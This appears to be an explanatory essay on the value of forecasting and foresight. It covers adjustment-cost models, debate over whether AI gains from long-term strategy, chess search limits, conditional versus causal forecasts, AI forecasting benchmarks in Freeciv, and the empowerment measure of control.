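cost in one period = ½(new setting − ideal)² + ½α(new setting − old setting)²

Here α measures how expensive change is. Because the change is squared, one large change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the firm has a reason to start early. Every period it receives new forecasts for all later periods. For example, it gets a forecast for March in January and another, usually better, in February.

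A simple case shows what early warning is worth. Suppose the ideal output will rise by 12 units and stay there, and the firm learns this for certain some time in advance. If it then adjusts in the best possible way, and later costs count as much as present ones, its total cost is:

| Warning | Total cost if α = 1 | Total cost if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 194.5 |
| 1 period | 34.0 | 156.2 |
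| 2 periods | 32.5 | 135.7 |
| 4 periods | 32.2 | 119.1 |
| Unlimited | 32.2 | 112.4 |

A firm gets most of the possible saving from one period's warning when change is cheap, and about 92% of it from four periods' warning when change costs ten times as much. Earlier warning adds little because the firm wouldn't want to move far from the present ideal so soon.

Millner and Heyen allow for uncertain forecasts by giving the agent a fixed total amount of forecast accuracy to divide between the near and the distant future. Even when the distant future is much more uncertain, the agent puts most of the accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead. It puts very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even if change is very expensive. Later forecasts replace earlier ones, so an error in January's forecast for March matters less if the agent can correct it in February. If the analysis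 leaves out this updating, the result can reverse, and long-range forecasts look more valuable the further they reach.

Later forecasts don't help when a decision is final. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops if the weather turns bad two months after planting. An excellent forecast in July comes too late to help them choose in April. Engineers deciding the height of a dam have to consider floods many decades away, unless they design the dam so that it can be raised later.

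The model also leaves out some important cases. Its losses depend only on the distance from the ideal, so no mistake is fatal, whereas a firm that goes bankrupt can't adjust next month. It treats the ideals in different periods as unrelated, although in practice a good forecast for next year often helps predict the year after. And the agent can't influence its surroundings. Millner and Heyen think the model suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's efforts to limit it.

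### Whether intelligence pays less over long periods

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in setting long-term strategy, because the far future is hard to predict. As plans look further ahead, forecasting at first gets harder and rewards more skill. Beyond some horizon, nobody can do better than simple rules of thumb, which need only moderate skill.

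Barak and Edelman compare two ways of running a company. In one, AI systems suggest decisions and simulate their effects, but a person chooses, and each step has to improve something measurable, such as market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy too complicated to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons spread over thousands of variations. They see little evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and doubt that an AI with long-term goals would have a large advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

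As evidence they cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men who had taken cognitive tests for the army. The average score in the population is about 5:

| Profession | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
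| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The politicians and executives, whose decisions tend to have longer horizons, scored lower than the doctors, economists and lawyers but mostly earned more. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, replies that this would also happen if leaders needed some other quality, such as charisma, and few people had both that quality and a high score. The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman's reading, since the executives with the largest firms scored higher than other executives. Medical schools and law schools also select students by marks, so the professionals' scores may reflect the requirements for entering the job more than the ability needed to do it well.

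Heninger also corrects the argument about rules of thumb. Finding good ones and knowing when to use them can be very difficult, so the best possible performance doesn't necessarily require less skill beyond the horizon. But each further gain in intelligence brings less benefit there. On Heninger's view, a more intelligent agent may have a smaller advantage than people expect, but Barak and Edelman haven't shown that the advantage is close to zero.

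Millner and Heyen's model supports Barak and Edelman's claim that an elaborate plan for the distant future is rarely worth much, but it weakens the inference they draw from it. If a leader can do well over many years by making good short-range forecasts and adjusting often, then long-term success depends on the kind of skill Barak and Edelman expect AI to have. An AI executive wouldn't need a secret long-term plan. A person with AI advisers could adjust in the same way, so a contest between the two would depend on how much the person loses with each slower or less accurate decision.

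### Slightly better moves

Chess is the easiest place to see how much a series of slightly better decisions is worth. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn had the program Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves. Stockfish then looked for the best next move in each of the 100 positions, starting with a small search and doubling its size each time. Guinn compared the results with the three best moves from a search that spent about four hours on each position and evaluated 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) possible positions.

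Larger searches found much better moves at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. A search of a billion positions was no more likely to match the standard than one of eight million. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the size of the search changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Guinn concludes that exponential growth in computing power brings only modest gains in planning.

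With 100 positions, 5% means five changed moves, so the figure is rough. Counting changes is also a poor measure of improvement. The moves kept changing while their rate of agreement with the standard stayed the same, so some of the changes were probably between moves of nearly equal strength. A program can also improve without searching further. Guinn mentions that AlphaZero, which relied on a neural network trained to judge positions, had decisively beaten Stockfish in a 1,000-game match.

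Guinn then concedes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. This concession matters more than the experiment, although Guinn doesn't show how the figure was calculated. Under the Elo formula, an expected score of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If each of ten doublings added 70 points, the stronger player would lead by 700 points and score about 98%. The gains probably shrink before that, as the flat part of Guinn's results suggests, but even a few such steps would turn a small difference in foresight into a large difference in results.

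The effect is large because chess gives the better player many chances to use a small advantage, and because someone has to win. A farmer choosing one crop has only one chance, and bad weather can easily outweigh a slightly better forecast.

### What will happen and what would happen

A chess player comparing moves needs to know what would follow from each one. Predicting which move the player will make is a different task, and outside chess people easily confuse the two. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example. The company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a possible US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage at 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't.

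The model's forecast was that a disaster would be eight times more likely if the law passed. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its forecast assumed that if the law did pass, some shock had probably frightened politicians into it. The same shock would make a disaster likely. The forecast therefore reflected the circumstances in which such a law would pass and was little guide to the law's effects, though a policymaker might conclude from it that the law would make a disaster eight times more likely.

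The following invented figures reproduce all three of the model's numbers. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shock, and that the law passes half the time after a shock but only 0.5% of the time without one:

| Chance of a disaster | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| If there is a shock | 95% | 90% |
| If there is no shock | 7% | 5% |
| Given what politicians choose | 8% | 62% |
| If someone imposed the choice regardless | 9% | 7% |

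The law makes a disaster less likely whether or not there is a shock, yet disasters are far more common where it passes. Statisticians write the third row as P(Y | X), the chance of Y given that X happens, and the fourth as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if someone makes X happen. A forecaster can get the third row exactly right and still give bad advice about whether to pass the law. This is why, under the world-model theorem, agents that face changes in their environment need a causal model.

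In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes one way to derive causal forecasts from conditional ones. The forecaster makes a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances that might affect both the decision and the outcome, as in the first two rows, then weights the forecasts by how likely each combination is. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but would take an AI little effort. The method fails if nobody thinks to include the shock. Alexander says that at least one company tries something similar, but that no studies show how well it works.

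FutureSearch uses a simpler method. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the person about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this gives causal answers when a single known person is deciding and supplies the background, and the decision is coming soon and is hard to reverse. A grant-maker choosing whether to fund an applicant usually meets these conditions. FutureSearch has tested the underlying forecaster on ordinary questions, but its evidence for the causal answers is mainly that the reasoning looks sound.

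### How well AI forecasts the effects of actions

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about level with professional forecasters on ordinary questions, but they seemed to be behind on conditional ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp what a condition was. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person.

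Causal forecasts are hard to score because we can't rerun history with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) therefore uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which simulated civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight. AI models receive a report on a game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the game continue. In one test they made a civilisation a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

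All nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change than when not told. The average gains were small, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, even though forecasts made without knowing of the change are easy to beat. In one of the games, the richest civilisation had 455 gold at turn 60, so a model could improve its treasury forecast just by adding 500.

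Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models were only reacting to the word "if". An empty condition barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score, from 0.169 to 0.165, while the condition about the republic raised it to 0.360, so the model was responding to the condition's content. But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the gains reported for the main test. Lee and colleagues describe the tests as demonstrations. The game's computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, so they adapt less than people would.

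The same models did poorly on long-range questions even without a change to the game. Their average Brier score was 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for questions 210 turns ahead. At the longer range, they would have done better by answering 50% every time. They may not have known enough to forecast that far ahead, but they were also overconfident, because a forecaster aware of that limit would have given probabilities closer to 50%. All nine models are older than the best models of late 2026.

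Newer models won't necessarily avoid such mistakes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models made worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes for quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course. For example, by the last turns of the test, about half of the treasuries in Freeciv were below a level that the model had given them a 90% chance of reaching. A planner who relied on those forecasts would have prepared for far too few shortfalls.

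The game could eventually give much better evidence. Researchers can restart it many times from the same saved turn, with and without a change, and measure how often each outcome follows. They could then compare a model's forecast with the actual probability instead of a single result, which is all an election gives them.

### Options whose effects an agent can foresee

If an agent can't tell what its actions would lead to, having more of them is no help. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, propose a measure of control that takes this into account. They treat an agent's actions as messages sent through the world to its own senses. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry about what the agent later observes:

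empowerment = maximum of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

S is the later observation and A is the action, or series of actions, that comes before it. H(S) is the entropy of the observation for someone who doesn't know which action the agent takes. H(S | A) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who does know. The maximum is over how often the agent might choose each action. For a machine with a few buttons and up to four possible results, the figures are:

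| Buttons | H(S) | H(S given A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, each with its own certain result | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two, each with its own certain result | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Four, each giving its own result 70% of the time and each other result 10% | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Four, all with the same certain result | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four, each with a random result | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

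Two reliable buttons give an agent more control than four that work 70% of the time. Four buttons with random results give it no control, even though pressing one could make anything happen.

When each action has only one possible result, an agent's empowerment equals the maximum uncertainty its choice can create for onlookers. The sailor who could reach any of four harbours had 2 bits of empowerment over where she would be on Thursday, equal to her family's 2 bits of uncertainty about it.

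Empowerment doesn't measure how useful an agent's control is. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent in the dark that can produce a flash and see it. The flash adds to its empowerment even if it serves no purpose. The measure also leaves out effects that the agent never perceives. An agent with little empowerment may still do very well if its surroundings happen to be good.

Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can gain empowerment without any change in its available actions, by learning about the conditions that determine what those actions do. Suppose someone rewires the four reliable buttons at random before every press and leaves a note of the new wiring. An agent that can't read the note has 0 bits of empowerment, because each button might do anything. Reading the note raises that to 2 bits, though no note could help if the results were truly random.

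Predicting the future and changing it are therefore related. An agent can change the future without foreseeing the result, as people do when their movements disturb the air and eventually alter the weather. But it can steer the future only as far as it can tell what difference its actions will make. Better prediction gives the agent reading the note more ways to act.
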